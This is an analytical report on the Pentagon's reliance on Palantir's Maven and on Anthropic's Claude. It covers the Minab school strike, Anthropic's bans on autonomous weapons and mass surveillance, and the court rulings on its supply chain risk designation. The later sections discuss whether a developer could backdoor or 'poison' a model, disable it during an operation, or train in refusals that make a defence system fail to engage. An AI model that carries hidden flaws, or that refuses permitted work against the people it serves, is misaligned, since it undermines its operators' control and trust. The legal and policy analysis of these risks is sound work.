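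The army received one bid, according to the contract notice reproduced in EnvZone's *$10B Contract Transitions Palantir's Existing Work Under Unified Army Agreement* (2025). The procurement database HigherGov lists the award as sole source, on the ground that only one company could supply the product. The single bid is weak grounds for criticism, because the army was buying Palantir's own software, which few other firms could have offered. The army had already made itself dependent on Palantir through the 75 contracts it was now merging.

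Allies have bought the system too. NATO acquired a version in March 2025. In late 2026 Poland signed a five-year agreement worth about $300 million to give every branch of its forces access, under the name Saturn. Its defence minister said the Polish military alone would hold the keys, servers and information, according to TechRadar's *Palantir signs another major government defense deal*. That should stop Palantir from reading Polish data and might let Poland keep the software running for a time during a dispute, but Poland would still need the company for updates and repairs.

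Maven began as an experiment and is now a permanent part of the US military. On 9 March 2026 the deputy defence secretary, Steve Feinberg, ordered the Pentagon to make it a "programme of record", a formally approved programme with its own line in the budget, by the end of September. He also moved oversight to the Pentagon's AI office and put the army in charge of future contracts with Palantir, according to a Reuters report published by Newsmax (*Pentagon to Use Palantir AI as Core Military System*, 2026). A Pentagon official told a conference that the number of users had risen from about 50,000 in January to more than 100,000 in September (Harper, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*, 2026). The Pentagon's AI chief, Cameron Stanley, said that Maven had replaced "six, eight, ten" other systems (Croxton, *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app*, 2026). Each system the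 military retires leaves it with fewer alternatives if it has to give up Maven.

### A model inside another company's product

Palantir does not own everything in Maven either. The system's language features, which let analysts question the data in plain English or search for patterns across thousands of detections, run on other companies' large language models. Palantir supplies these through a software layer called AIP. Few models were available on the Pentagon's classified networks, and the one Maven used there was Anthropic's Claude. Palantir and Anthropic announced their partnership in November 2024.

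Under this layered contract, the Pentagon has an agreement with Palantir, and Palantir has one with the model's developer. The developer may have no agreement with the soldiers and analysts who use its model. If the developer forbids a use, the ban binds Palantir, but it binds the Pentagon only if Palantir includes it in their contract. If an officer then breaks the ban, the developer can complain to Palantir or stop supplying the model, but it has no contract with the Pentagon to enforce.

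It may never hear of the breach, because the records of use are on classified networks and Palantir is the company with staff on site. Several former senior officers now work for Palantir at Central Command's headquarters, where they keep the software running.

Google was in much the same position in 2017, as a subcontractor to ECS Federal. Greene could tell her staff what the software would not do, but the signers of the letter had good reason to doubt that Google could hold the Pentagon to those limits.

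Anthropic is an imperfect example because it also signed a contract directly with the Pentagon in July 2025. That gave it its own say, and in 2026, after a dispute over its use restrictions, the Pentagon ordered Claude out of its systems. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, then admitted that the department had been "single-threaded" on one AI vendor and that connecting others to classified systems took a lot of work. Still, Palantir says its software can run on models from many developers. Replacing a model inside Maven is slow, but replacing Maven itself would mean rebuilding the links to well over a hundred data sources and retraining 100,000 people.

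### The strike on the school in Minab

The United States and Israel went to war with Iran on 28 February 2026. Maven helped American forces strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and 13,000 in 38 days. One of the first day's targets was the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran, where two American Tomahawk missiles killed more than 150 people, most of them children. O'Connor (2026), in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, counts 156 dead, including 120 children. By another count, at least 123 children died.

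By 26 November 2026 the Pentagon had still not released the findings of its inquiry into the Iran school strike. In July, members of Congress were pressing for their release (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). Most of what is public about the cause comes from unnamed officials involved in the inquiry, who spoke to the Los Angeles Times for *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026). They said the report had been nearly complete for months. A Pentagon spokesperson said only that the incident remained under investigation.

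The firmest evidence comes from commercial satellite images. The school stood on land that had been part of an Iranian Revolutionary Guard naval compound. By 2017 it was walled off from the base and had its own entrances, and an image from 2018 shows painted walls, a football pitch and play markings. American intelligence records still listed the site as a Revolutionary Guard facility. One analyst noticed the changes as early as 2019 but recorded them in a system that was not connected to the main database used for targeting.

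The officials said the error then got through Maven, which took in the site with other candidates and recommended it as a target for the first day. Staff had once spent hours preparing such target lists, and Maven cut much of that work to minutes. The administration wanted an overwhelming opening assault, which left less time to settle the targets. Some people at Central Command also expected Maven to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence, though it is not clear why.

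Nobody from the Pentagon's civilian-harm teams reviewed the site. The defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, had dismantled most of these teams, and Central Command's team had shrunk from ten people to one. Such reviews were usual but not required, and it is uncertain whether one would have caught the mistake.

On this account, the error began with the outdated record. Maven's part is harder to judge, but the software seems to have passed on a false entry very quickly to people who believed it was checking for such errors. Nothing published so far suggests that its image recognition mistook a school for a barracks.

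Palantir says that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies" and that there is no evidence its software was at fault. Two people familiar with its Pentagon contracts agreed that the government keeps primary responsibility for the quality of the data it supplies, but said that people who use such tools often develop working assumptions that differ from the contract. After the strike, Palantir added functions that re-examine the intelligence behind a target and flag inconsistencies. A person familiar with the work said that these functions had already detected some anomalies.

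The company could therefore build the check that Central Command's staff had imagined, and did so within months. Larry Lewis, a former adviser to the State and Defense Departments on civilian harm, told O'Connor that militaries rarely ask for such features and so do not get them. He thought checking the answer afterwards mattered more than whether a human or a machine made the decision.

### Who answers for the error

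The state is responsible for the strike itself. In September 2026 United Nations investigators found reasonable grounds to conclude that it was a war crime, and said that the United States had failed to do everything feasible to verify the target. The duty to verify targets is the same whether an army owns, licenses or rents its software.

The contract determines how responsibility is divided between the state and its supplier, and here it apparently left data quality to the government. Palantir's defence is therefore probably sound as a matter of contract. But commanders relied on a check that Palantir had never promised, and no one on either side seems to have corrected them. A contract can prevent this misunderstanding by listing the checks the software performs and those it does not. An army that wrote its own software would also need to tell its officers what the software does and does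 not check, but it could not blame a supplier when they got it wrong.

Ownership matters more after an error. To learn why Maven recommended the school, investigators need its records and may need to examine how it ranks targets. The state can inspect a system it owns, but it needs the supplier's cooperation or a contractual right to inspect one it licenses. In *The Business of Military AI* (2026), Toh and Ayoub question whether the Pentagon has enough access to proprietary systems to examine them properly and monitor their performance. Layered contracts make investigation harder, because the answer may depend on a model whose developer is not a party to the agreement. No one has published evidence that a language model helped select the school.

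### Privatisation, speed and competition

Toh and Mullins trace the Pentagon's dependence on Palantir and the AI developers to a change that began decades ago. During the Second World War, government planners set the terms on which industry produced weapons, including prices and wages. From the end of the 1970s, the government increasingly left companies to develop technology and shed much of its own capacity to produce weapons, maintain them and manage their purchase. Officials expected commercial competition to bring faster and cheaper innovation, but after the Cold War defence budgets fell, the industry merged into a handful of dominant firms, and costs did not come down. Toh and Mullins see AI as the latest and possibly most serious stage of this change. The military mostly rents the technology that shapes decisions about whom to strike, which limits its power to control or oversee that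 technology.

Writing for the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute at New York University, Toh and Ayoub examined procurement data and found that money for AI increasingly goes to a few companies. Palantir and Anduril, which makes autonomous weapons, have increased their share of defence revenue faster than most comparable contractors.

Maven's history applies better to Palantir than to Claude. Public money paid for Maven's development, which gave the Pentagon some bargaining power that it could have used to get broader rights or to keep a team able to run the system. Large language models came from private investment in products for civilian customers. A bigger government workforce might have made the Pentagon a shrewder buyer of these models, but it is hard to believe that it would have built models as good.

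Supporters of commercial buying point to speed, and they have good evidence for it. A targeting cell of 20 people did work that had needed 2,000, and the number of users doubled between January and September 2026. Purchasing can also be quick. In September 2026 Palantir won a $48.1 million award to replace nine old systems for managing ammunition after a six-week, three-stage competition, according to Observer's *Alex Karp, Palmer Luckey and the Pentagon's New Defense-Tech Order* (2026).

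More strikes did not bring victory. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, told O'Connor that leaders had confused the speed and scale of strikes with military success. By July the head of Central Command was reportedly warning that the target list was mostly exhausted, and the conflict was still going on in November.

The case for competition was strongest in the early years. When Google left, the Pentagon found other suppliers and the project continued. In 2019 the head of the Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon's office for working with technology companies, said that 60 firms had applied to its latest call for an AI project. Peter Thiel, who co-founded Palantir and so had an interest in the matter, thought the quarrel over Maven had done some good by making Silicon Valley admit that AI was a military technology. Competition is much weaker now that one company's platform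 connects the data, the models and the weapons. Rivals can still bid for separate tasks, as they did in the six-week contest, but only one company bid for the army's main agreement. The army's chief information officer told reporters that it would be "one of many" such deals, according to Defense One's *The Army's giant data deal with Palantir is a harbinger* (2025). Several large agreements would give the army more suppliers, though each might still have little competition in its own field.

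Toh and Mullins want the government to rebuild its ability to develop, maintain and oversee key parts of its AI, starting with the data systems, and to accept the inefficiency and upfront cost. They do not want the Pentagon to stop buying commercial technology, which they accept can save money and draw on private innovation. The Pentagon is asking Congress to fund AI Arsenal, a programme that overlaps with their proposal. Under it, the government would own data centres that contractors operate, though the software on the machines could still belong to Palantir.

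The failure at Minab started with data, which supports their decision to begin there. It also suggests that ownership should not be their only concern. The government already owned the targeting database and employed the analyst who noticed the school, but in seven years nobody connected the analyst's finding to the database.

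## Anthropic's use restrictions and the Pentagon's refusal

Anthropic, whose language model Claude ran inside Maven, took a different course from Google. It wanted to keep supplying the American military, including for classified work, but would not license Claude for fully autonomous weapons or the mass surveillance of Americans. From September 2025 the Pentagon tried to negotiate an end to both restrictions. The attempt failed, and at the end of February 2026 the Pentagon ordered Claude removed from its systems.

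### The contract and its two bans

Claude reached military users from 2024 through other companies' platforms, including Palantir's. Anthropic built versions called Claude Gov for national security customers, with different safeguards from the commercial model. For instance, the commercial model may refuse to work with classified material, while Claude Gov is better at handling it. Both came with a usage policy, which lists what a customer may not do with the model. Anthropic's *Brief of Petitioner* (2026), filed in a lawsuit against the Pentagon, states that no customer has ever received a model without one. The Pentagon's terms had an addendum for government users and broadly prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and domestic mass surveillance, "among other things". The addendum does not seem to be public.

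According to the lawyers, the Pentagon did not object to these limits when it began using Claude Gov. Its security agency gave Anthropic a Top Secret clearance after 18 months of vetting, with the restrictions already in force. The July 2025 prototype agreement gave Anthropic a direct two-year contract worth up to $200 million.

Anthropic could do little to enforce the bans once a partner had installed Claude for military operations. Its lawyers write that the company then had no access to the model and could not run its monitoring tools or see how anyone used it. In practice this was closer to delivering a copy than to providing a service. Anthropic could shape a version before delivery, and the government tested each version before using it, but after that the bans depended on the Pentagon keeping its word.

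Anthropic's chief executive explained the bans on 26 February 2026 in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026). He called the partly autonomous weapons now used in Ukraine vital, and thought that fully autonomous weapons, which select and engage targets with no human involved, might prove critical to national defence. He objected to using fully autonomous weapons now because, he argued, today's models are not reliable enough and nobody has yet built the safeguards to replace a trained soldier's judgement. He said the Pentagon had not accepted Anthropic's offer to work with it on reliability research. The weapons ban was therefore provisional, at least in its reasoning, and better models would weaken the case for it.

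Anthropic had a different reason for the surveillance ban. US agencies can buy detailed records of Americans' movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant. A single record reveals little, and few agencies could have employed enough analysts to combine them all. Amodei argued that AI can now combine these records automatically into a picture of any person's life, across the whole population. In his view, this kind of mass surveillance is legal only because lawmakers have not caught up with the technology. The ban still allowed foreign intelligence and counterintelligence work.

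### The "any lawful use" memorandum

On 9 January 2026 Hegseth sent the Pentagon's leaders a strategy for military AI, which the Department of War (2026) has published in full. It requires the Pentagon to use models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications". It also gave officials 180 days, until 8 July, to put standard "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services.

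The demand predates the memorandum. Anthropic's lawyers date it to September 2025, when the company and the Pentagon began discussing whether to put Claude on GenAI.mil, the platform that gives Pentagon staff access to commercial AI models. Hegseth later made the demand a condition for every supplier. Explaining the priorities behind it, he wrote that the Pentagon must accept that moving too slowly is a greater risk than "imperfect alignment", meaning models that do not behave quite as intended.

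The clause leaves only the limits set by law and by the Pentagon's own rules. Defense One (2026) reads it to mean that a use of AI need only meet the same legal standard that the Pentagon applies to force in general.

How much protection remains depends on whether the existing limits are law or policy. The law of war and the Constitution bind the Pentagon whatever its contracts contain. But its main document on autonomous weapons, Directive 3000.09, is departmental policy. The Pentagon could break the directive and still act lawfully, and the defence secretary can rewrite it without a vote in Congress. In June 2026 President Trump told him to update it within 90 days.

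### How the talks broke down

Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, took over its AI work in August 2025 and read the suppliers' contracts. He told Pirate Wires (2026) that he found "25 pages" of things he could not do with Claude, and that the Biden officials who signed the first Anthropic deals had been "asleep at the wheel". His criticism may be fair to the 2024 deals, but the $200 million agreement dates from six months into Trump's second term.

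Michael described the talks as three months of working through scenarios. In one, hundreds of drones attack a sleeping base and only an automated laser can stop them. In another, hypersonic missiles leave 90 seconds to respond. He said Anthropic's negotiators granted an exception for the drones and were open to one for the missiles. Having to ask for exceptions wore him down, because he could not foresee every one that a department of three million people would need.

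Michael called the American raid on Venezuela in early January, which captured President Nicolás Maduro, the "trigger point". Palantir supported the raid, and its software used Claude. By Michael's account, a senior Anthropic executive later asked Palantir how Claude had been used and implied that the company might withdraw the model or add a restriction if it disapproved. Palantir told the Pentagon. Anthropic says Michael's account is false and that it discussed only routine technical matters with its partners. Public evidence does not settle who is right. Under a layered contract, though, Anthropic could not see how the model was used, so asking Palantir was probably its only way to find out.

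On 24 February Amodei met Hegseth in Washington. According to Anthropic's lawyers, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and then gave Anthropic until 27 February to accept all lawful uses. If Anthropic refused, he would either designate it a supply chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to take what he needed. The designation is a finding that a supplier endangers national security and must stay out of covered contracts. Amodei refused on 26 February, pointing out that one threat treated Claude as a danger to national security and the other as essential.

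The next day Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products. About an hour later Hegseth announced the designation, barred military contractors from any commercial activity with the company, and required it to keep serving the Pentagon for up to six months. Negotiations continued, and on 4 March Michael wrote to Amodei, "I think we are very close here". The formal notice arrived later that day. In *Where things stand with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) said the notice covered only the use of Claude as a direct part of Pentagon contracts, which is much narrower than what Hegseth had announced.

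A memorandum of 6 March gave all parts of the Pentagon, and its contractors, 180 days to stop using Claude in defence work. Hegseth also cancelled the $200 million agreement. He had made the designation under two statutes. A California judge ruled for Anthropic on one in August, and a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the designation under the other in September.

### Removing Claude during a war

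The United States attacked Iran the day after Hegseth's announcement, so the order to remove Claude came when the military especially needed it. *Pentagon stops using Anthropic AI tools after blacklisting company, BBC told*, a BBC report republished by MyJoyOnline, cites former officials and contractors who had worked with the Pentagon on AI and who said that staff used Claude throughout the dispute, especially to gather and analyse intelligence. Analysts working in Maven fed satellite images, drone footage and other data to Claude and other language models for tasks that included identifying possible targets, though these accounts do not link Claude to a particular strike. Officials also used the technology to write one-page briefs for their superiors.

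The Pentagon missed its first deadlines, in late August and early September. On 10 September Michael told reporters that about 90 percent of the classified work had moved to other models, that everything in Maven had moved "months ago", and that the rest would follow by the end of the month (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). On 5 October a Pentagon official told the BBC that the department had stopped using Anthropic's products. The BBC's sources said that Claude had been in use as recently as the week before, including in operations against Iran. If both accounts are accurate, the Pentagon only just met the 30 September deadline.

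Removing Anthropic took seven months, even though the defence secretary wanted the company gone and it had promised to help with the handover. Lauren Kahn, a former defence official now at Georgetown University, told the BBC that the delay showed these models are not "plug and play".

It is hard to tell how good the replacements are. The Pentagon has signed contracts with OpenAI, Google and xAI. Michael said that Maven's users liked the newer versions of ChatGPT "a lot better" than Claude and found xAI's Grok much faster than either. But he had an interest in saying so, and a former senior official recalled that when the order first came, there was concern about moving to OpenAI's tools. Another official told Vincent that 20 minutes with Claude at home achieved as much as four hours on government systems. But that official blamed GenAI.mil, which doesn't let users build agents or connect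 a model to an inbox, so the comparison is weak evidence about the models themselves.

The removal may not be complete. Asked on television on 20 November whether the Pentagon used Claude at all, Michael said it did not use it for "war activities", supply chain work or the things Anthropic refuses to do. That answer was narrower than the one his department gave in October. In May he had described Anthropic's Mythos model, which is good at finding and repairing software flaws, as a separate matter for the whole government. The administration was also divided. Michael had to reaffirm the ban in September after remarks by the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick (Curi, 2026, *Top Pentagon official reaffirms Anthropic blacklist despite Lutnick comments*). Later that month Trump met Amodei twice at the White House and praised him in front of reporters.

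### What the terms forbade

The two sides describe the disputed terms very differently. Anthropic has said since February that it supports every lawful national security use of AI except two. Michael says the restrictions went much further. In March he said they ruled out planning missile and bomb strikes, among other things. In the November interview, quoted in Freedom Bunker (2026), he said that Anthropic's terms of service bar "battlefield management applications" and weapons development, and asked who was in the Pentagon's supply chain "besides weapons developers".

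Much of Michael's claim is true of Anthropic's general terms. Anthropic's *Usage Policy*, as in force in late November 2026, forbids customers to use Claude to design, produce or test weapons, or to write software for targeting and fire control. It applies to anyone who uses Claude, including through a cloud company or a reseller, so a missile manufacturer with an ordinary subscription would break the policy by using Claude to design a missile. This is the strongest part of his claim, since he was talking about the companies that supply the Pentagon.

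"Battlefield management" is less clear. The policy lists it, along with facial recognition and predictive policing, as an example in a rule against targeting or tracking people without their consent. An older version used Michael's exact phrase, "battlefield management applications", in a similar rule about covert tracking. Software that only schedules fuel convoys does not seem to fall under either version. But most battlefield systems track enemy soldiers without their consent, so on a plain reading the rule covers much of what commanders want.

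Anthropic's general terms are not the Pentagon's terms, however, as its policy lets it agree different limits with government customers. *Exceptions to our Usage Policy* (2026), dated 16 March, gives foreign intelligence analysis as an example and states that the bans on designing or using weapons remain. Read alone, that page supports Michael, but it fits badly with what the Pentagon was doing. Amodei wrote in February that the military used Claude for operational planning and cyber operations, and he raised no complaint. Either the Pentagon's addendum was looser than the published exceptions, or Anthropic was publicly describing breaches of its own contract as a success, which is much less likely.

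The phrase "among other things" in the lawyers' brief confirms that the original terms contained more than two bans, so Michael may well be right about the 25 pages he read in 2025. But according to the lawyers, Anthropic had offered to modify the rest, and only the two bans were still in dispute in February. The Pentagon does not appear to have contested that. It demanded that all lawful uses be allowed, and Amodei refused to give up the last two exceptions. Michael's November claim is therefore misleading about why the talks failed, though it is largely accurate about what a defence contractor would find in Anthropic's standard terms.

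### Who should set the limits of war

The Pentagon's argument starts from accountability. Decisions about force can kill people and start wars, so democracies leave them to officials whom voters can remove, and those officials act through a chain of command that answers to them. If a ban set by Anthropic's unelected executives binds soldiers, a private company has decided a question of war policy, and voters who disagree have no way to change it. Thayer (2026), writing for the America First Policy Institute in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, argues that a company cannot expect to become embedded in military systems "while reserving a private veto over lawful operations".

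The Pentagon's argument is partly practical. A commander may use models from several suppliers through one screen. If each supplier had its own list of banned uses, the commander would have to know which model was answering before knowing what was allowed. Anthropic's public criteria for exceptions also help the Pentagon's case. They include the degree of "independent and democratic oversight" over an agency, so a company decides whether the government is democratic enough to get looser terms.

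Both sides accept that a company may refuse to sell to the state and that the state may refuse to buy. They disagree about whether a company may sell with a condition attached. Thayer accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business. Amodei accepts that the Pentagon makes military decisions and may choose other contractors. Rita Lin, the California judge, wrote in March that if the worry was the chain of command, the Pentagon "could just stop using Claude", as quoted in Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Wins Court Order Pausing Trump Ban on AI Tool*.

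One reply to the Pentagon is that a supplier's use restriction has no force until the government accepts it. Astral Codex Ten's *The Pentagon Threatens Anthropic*, a blog post defending the company, points out that the limits were in the original contract, which the Pentagon had agreed to. On this view, accountable officials accepted the limits, and voters can blame them for it. The argument works well for the systems where Claude was already running, but it is weaker for GenAI.mil, a new deployment for which the Pentagon was free to set new requirements. It also assumes that the buyer has alternatives, which the Pentagon lacked in early 2026, largely because of its own actions.

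The argument that law lags behind capability applies mainly to surveillance. The Pentagon can answer that the remedy for an outdated law is a new law, and that a company should take its case to Congress. Michael also said that AI companies buy databases and copy the internet on a huge scale, and asked why the Pentagon should be unable to. But people fear state surveillance because the state can investigate and arrest them, which Anthropic cannot do. Michael added that domestic surveillance is "not our business" and belongs to other departments, but the National Security Agency, which intercepts communications, is part of the Pentagon. If the Pentagon really has no interest in watching Americans, the ban would have restricted it very little.

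Trump's June memorandum on AI does not fill the gap, because its ban on "unauthorized or unlawful surveillance activities" leaves the lawful purchase of records unrestricted. Small Wars Journal notes that the memorandum also sets up no dedicated oversight mechanism for this prohibition, so enforcement falls to commanders and agency heads.

The accountability argument seems weakest for mass surveillance. Officials have authority over war because voters control them, and mass surveillance of voters could undermine that control, so an appeal to elections is a poor reason for a company to help with it. Congress could still limit such surveillance better than a contract, because a company can change its policy or lose the business to a less scrupulous rival.

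Anthropic's best argument for the weapons ban is technical. An engine maker can refuse to sell an engine for speeds at which it tends to fail without claiming any say over how the air force operates. Similarly, Amodei's claim that current models are too unreliable doesn't depend on who governs the use of force. The Pentagon could dispute that claim, though, because it would test a weapon under military conditions that Anthropic never sees. If the tests went well, the company's refusal would start to look like a policy choice. Michael wants automation most for the proposed Golden Dome missile shield, where a human in the loop may be too slow to help. Automation there should be judged against the human error rate as well as against perfection.

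### A ban written in advance and a power to interrupt

Michael's internal risk assessment accused Anthropic of seeking an "operational veto", a phrase that conflates a contractual veto with a technical one. The Pentagon knows about a written ban before it signs, so it can plan to use another system for the forbidden task, but it cannot do that when a supplier interrupts an operation already under way. As written, Anthropic's two bans were purely contractual. Its lawyers say it had no technical means of interrupting operations, a point that the two courts examined.

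The difference between a ban and a veto can blur when the wording is vague. Amodei defined fully autonomous weapons as those that select and engage targets with no human involved. An automatic laser that shoots down drones fits that definition, but it fits the lawyers' phrase, "lethal autonomous warfare", much less well, because nobody is aboard the drones. Someone has to decide which reading applies, and if that person works for the supplier and the drones are already in the air, the supplier in effect has a veto. Michael says Anthropic proposed something very like this, telling him to call whenever he needed an exception. Anthropic calls that "patently false", and Michael says 20 people in the room could confirm his account.

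A better contract could have dealt with most of this. The parties could have exempted defence against unmanned weapons and included the standard defence-contract rule that a contractor must keep working while a dispute is pending. In an emergency, the Pentagon would then have followed its own reading of the contract, and Anthropic could have challenged it afterwards. That would have protected operations and kept the ban, although Anthropic would still have needed some way to learn of a breach.

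Two other forms of influence would have remained. A model trained to refuse certain requests would do so immediately, without a decision by anyone at the company, though careful testing should reveal most refusals beforehand. The company could also decline to deliver the next version, which would not stop an operation but would matter within months, particularly because the Pentagon's own strategy demands the latest models within 30 days of release.

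Trump's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (White House, 2026) requires agencies to ensure, through contract clauses "or other means", that no company can block the use of an AI system the military depends on, disable or degrade it, or materially change it without the government's knowledge and approval. A contractual ban on certain uses arguably gives a company no such ability when the model is already installed on the Pentagon's networks. But the memorandum also requires agencies to end contracts, as far as the law allows, with companies that repeatedly act against its policies, including where they are subcontractors, as Anthropic was to Palantir. Agency heads may grant exceptions of up to a year.

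Together with Hegseth's "any lawful use" clause, this should leave no room for either kind of limit. But OpenAI says its own Pentagon contracts rule out mass domestic surveillance and directing autonomous weapons, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

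## Two court rulings on supplier limits as a security risk

Anthropic challenged its supply chain risk designation in two courts on 9 March 2026. A supplier excluded under one of the two statutes Hegseth used can appeal only to the federal appeals court in Washington, known as the D.C. Circuit. The rest of the dispute went to a trial court in San Francisco, where Judge Rita Lin ruled for Anthropic on 27 August. On 25 September the D.C. Circuit ruled for the Pentagon, two to one. The judges considered much the same events and barely disagreed about what Anthropic could do to a model once the Pentagon had it, but they disagreed about whether that mattered.

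### "An adversary" and "any person"

The older statute, section 3252 of title 10 of the US Code, arose from Congress's concern in 2010 that global supply chains had left the Pentagon's networks open to attack. As Lin explains in *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026), it covers the risk that "an adversary" may "sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, or otherwise subvert" a national security system. The Pentagon's 2012 instructions mention foreign intelligence and terrorists. The secretary may use the power only to protect sensitive systems, such as those for intelligence, command or weapons. He must first find in writing that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available, and he must tell Congress which ones he considered. The statute does not require him to warn the supplier, presumably because Congress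 was thinking of hostile foreigners.

Section 4713 of title 41 is part of the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 and covers information technology that agencies buy. Its definition of supply chain risk, which Judge Gregory Katsas quotes in the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), includes risk from "any person". The definition's list of acts ends with "otherwise manipulate", where the older law has "otherwise subvert". As under the older law, the agency head must find that no less intrusive measure would be enough. Section 4713 also entitles the supplier to notice and a chance to respond before the decision, but the agency head can postpone both if they find an urgent national security interest.

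The two courts split before their final rulings. On 26 March Lin suspended the measures before her, including the designation under section 3252. On 8 April the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the other designation while it heard the case. The court, as quoted in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against judges managing the Pentagon's supply of AI during a war. The Pentagon could therefore keep removing Claude under the other statute while Lin's injunction stopped it from acting under section 3252.

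### Whether Anthropic could reach a delivered model

In the California case, the Pentagon's whole written justification was a four-page memo by Emil Michael, dated 2 March, one working day after Hegseth announced the designation. Michael warned that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour mid-operation, that the model might degrade as the company fed it new data, and that it could contain hidden biases or backdoors. He did not explain how Anthropic would do any of this technically.

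Anthropic replied with sworn statements from its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, and the head of its public sector business, Thiyagu Ramasamy. The statements supported its lawyers' account that Anthropic has no access to a model after delivery. According to the statements, Claude Gov contains a monitoring tool that gives each request a risk score, but Anthropic cannot see the scores and the tool cannot block anything.

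Anthropic also cannot alter or shut down a model once it is delivered. The model does not change by itself, and the company cannot patch it like ordinary software, so it has to train a new model to replace the old one. Before the replacement, cloud providers and the Pentagon test the new model with prompts that imitate real tasks and compare its answers with those of other models and of people. Anthropic neither runs nor supervises these tests. The Pentagon then decides whether to install the new model.

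This applies only to Claude Gov on the Pentagon's systems. The commercial version of Claude has safeguards that detect harmful activity as it happens and can sometimes intervene, so its customers are not protected in the same way from intervention by the developer.

The government produced no evidence to the contrary, and it changed its position. On 17 March Michael swore that Anthropic's leaders were "reasonably likely" to alter Claude or shut it off before or during an operation. In his next statement, a week later, he dropped that claim and discussed only the risk in new versions. Government lawyers then wrote that real-time access was not the Pentagon's "true concern". They also conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" AI model, and did not claim that an audit of the Anthropic software already installed had found anything malicious. The government gave up the same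 claim in Washington, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026).

The evidence about access came from Anthropic, and no independent expert examined it for the court. But the Pentagon controlled the systems on which Claude ran and had good reason to contradict Anthropic if it could, so its silence is fairly strong confirmation of Anthropic's account.

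This left the possibility that Anthropic would "poison" a future model by training a hidden flaw into it. Nobody can fully rule that out, because engineers cannot work out a model's behaviour from its weights and testers can only sample it. Lin answered that the same is true of every supplier of such models, and that the Pentagon decides when a new version is installed.

### Lin's ruling

Lin held that section 3252 is about covert acts, "not overt, public positions regarding contract terms". Many of the Pentagon's technology suppliers could try to hide something in an update. Anthropic differed only in that it had asked questions and explained its refusal in public. Lin reasoned that if stubborn bargaining could make a supplier an adversary, the statute would put no limit on the secretary.

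Hegseth had also skipped steps. He stated that no less intrusive measure was available, but nothing in the record showed that anyone had considered one, and his six letters to congressional committees did not discuss any. The Pentagon's regulations assign the risk assessment to the under secretary for intelligence. Michael wrote it instead, while he was negotiating the contract with Anthropic.

She doubted that the stated reasons were the real ones. She cited Hegseth's threat to use the Defense Production Act, Michael's email about being "very close" to a deal, and the government's interest in Mythos. Anthropic had briefed senior officials on that model, and by April news outlets were reporting that the National Security Agency was using it. Officials would be unlikely to seek such work from a company they believed to be a saboteur.

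The California case also covered Trump's order to federal agencies and Hegseth's wider ban on contractors dealing with Anthropic. The government conceded that no statute allowed the contractor ban. Lin ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims, granted a permanent injunction and refused the government's request for a seven-day pause. Anthropic lost on its argument that the president had exceeded his constitutional powers, and on some claims against agencies that had taken only interim steps or none.

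### Training as control

Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, began by noting that Anthropic openly trains Claude to decline certain work, such as making biological or nuclear weapons, and to follow a written set of principles that it calls a constitution. These limits, he wrote, had more than once stopped Claude from doing what government users asked. Anthropic also wanted contractual bans on two military uses, and in his view the Pentagon could reasonably fear that the company would train those bans into Claude as well.

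If Anthropic trained a model to refuse certain uses, it would not need any access to the model afterwards, because the refusal would already be in the weights the Pentagon installed. Evidence that Anthropic could not reach a delivered model was therefore irrelevant. MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon's Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation* quotes Katsas as finding that Anthropic was "willing and able to enforce contractual restrictions through model training", so that a critical defence system might "fail to engage".

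Whether this counts as a supply chain risk depends on the word "manipulate". The majority took it to mean "arrange, operate, or control", with no suggestion of bad faith. On that reading, Anthropic manipulates Claude whenever it trains a limit into it. RedState's *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026) reports that Katsas called this more than a risk, a "certainty". He accepted that the company acted with "noble intentions". ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes him as writing that the definition turns "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". The majority had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions because her statute refers to an adversary and theirs does not.

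The wording of section 4713 supports the majority's reading. Congress attached "maliciously" to only one of the listed acts, and "extract data" implies no motive either. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* adds that "manipulate" appears twice in the definition, once for what the person does to the product and once for the effect on its use, and that the majority did not think the word consistently implied bad intent. The problem is that everyone who designs a product arranges how it works, so if the definition covers any such arrangement, only the statute's other conditions limit its scope.

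The technical premise is also sound. Training does determine how a model behaves after delivery, and it is a more dependable way to limit use than a contract clause that the developer cannot monitor. But the majority also needed to show a real prospect that Anthropic would train in the two bans, not just that it could. Lin found that the usage policy for Pentagon work was a "purely contractual limit" that Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing. The two findings are compatible if hers concerns the installed model and the majority's concerns the next one. Still, neither opinion identifies an instance of Anthropic training the weapons ban or the surveillance ban into Claude Gov.

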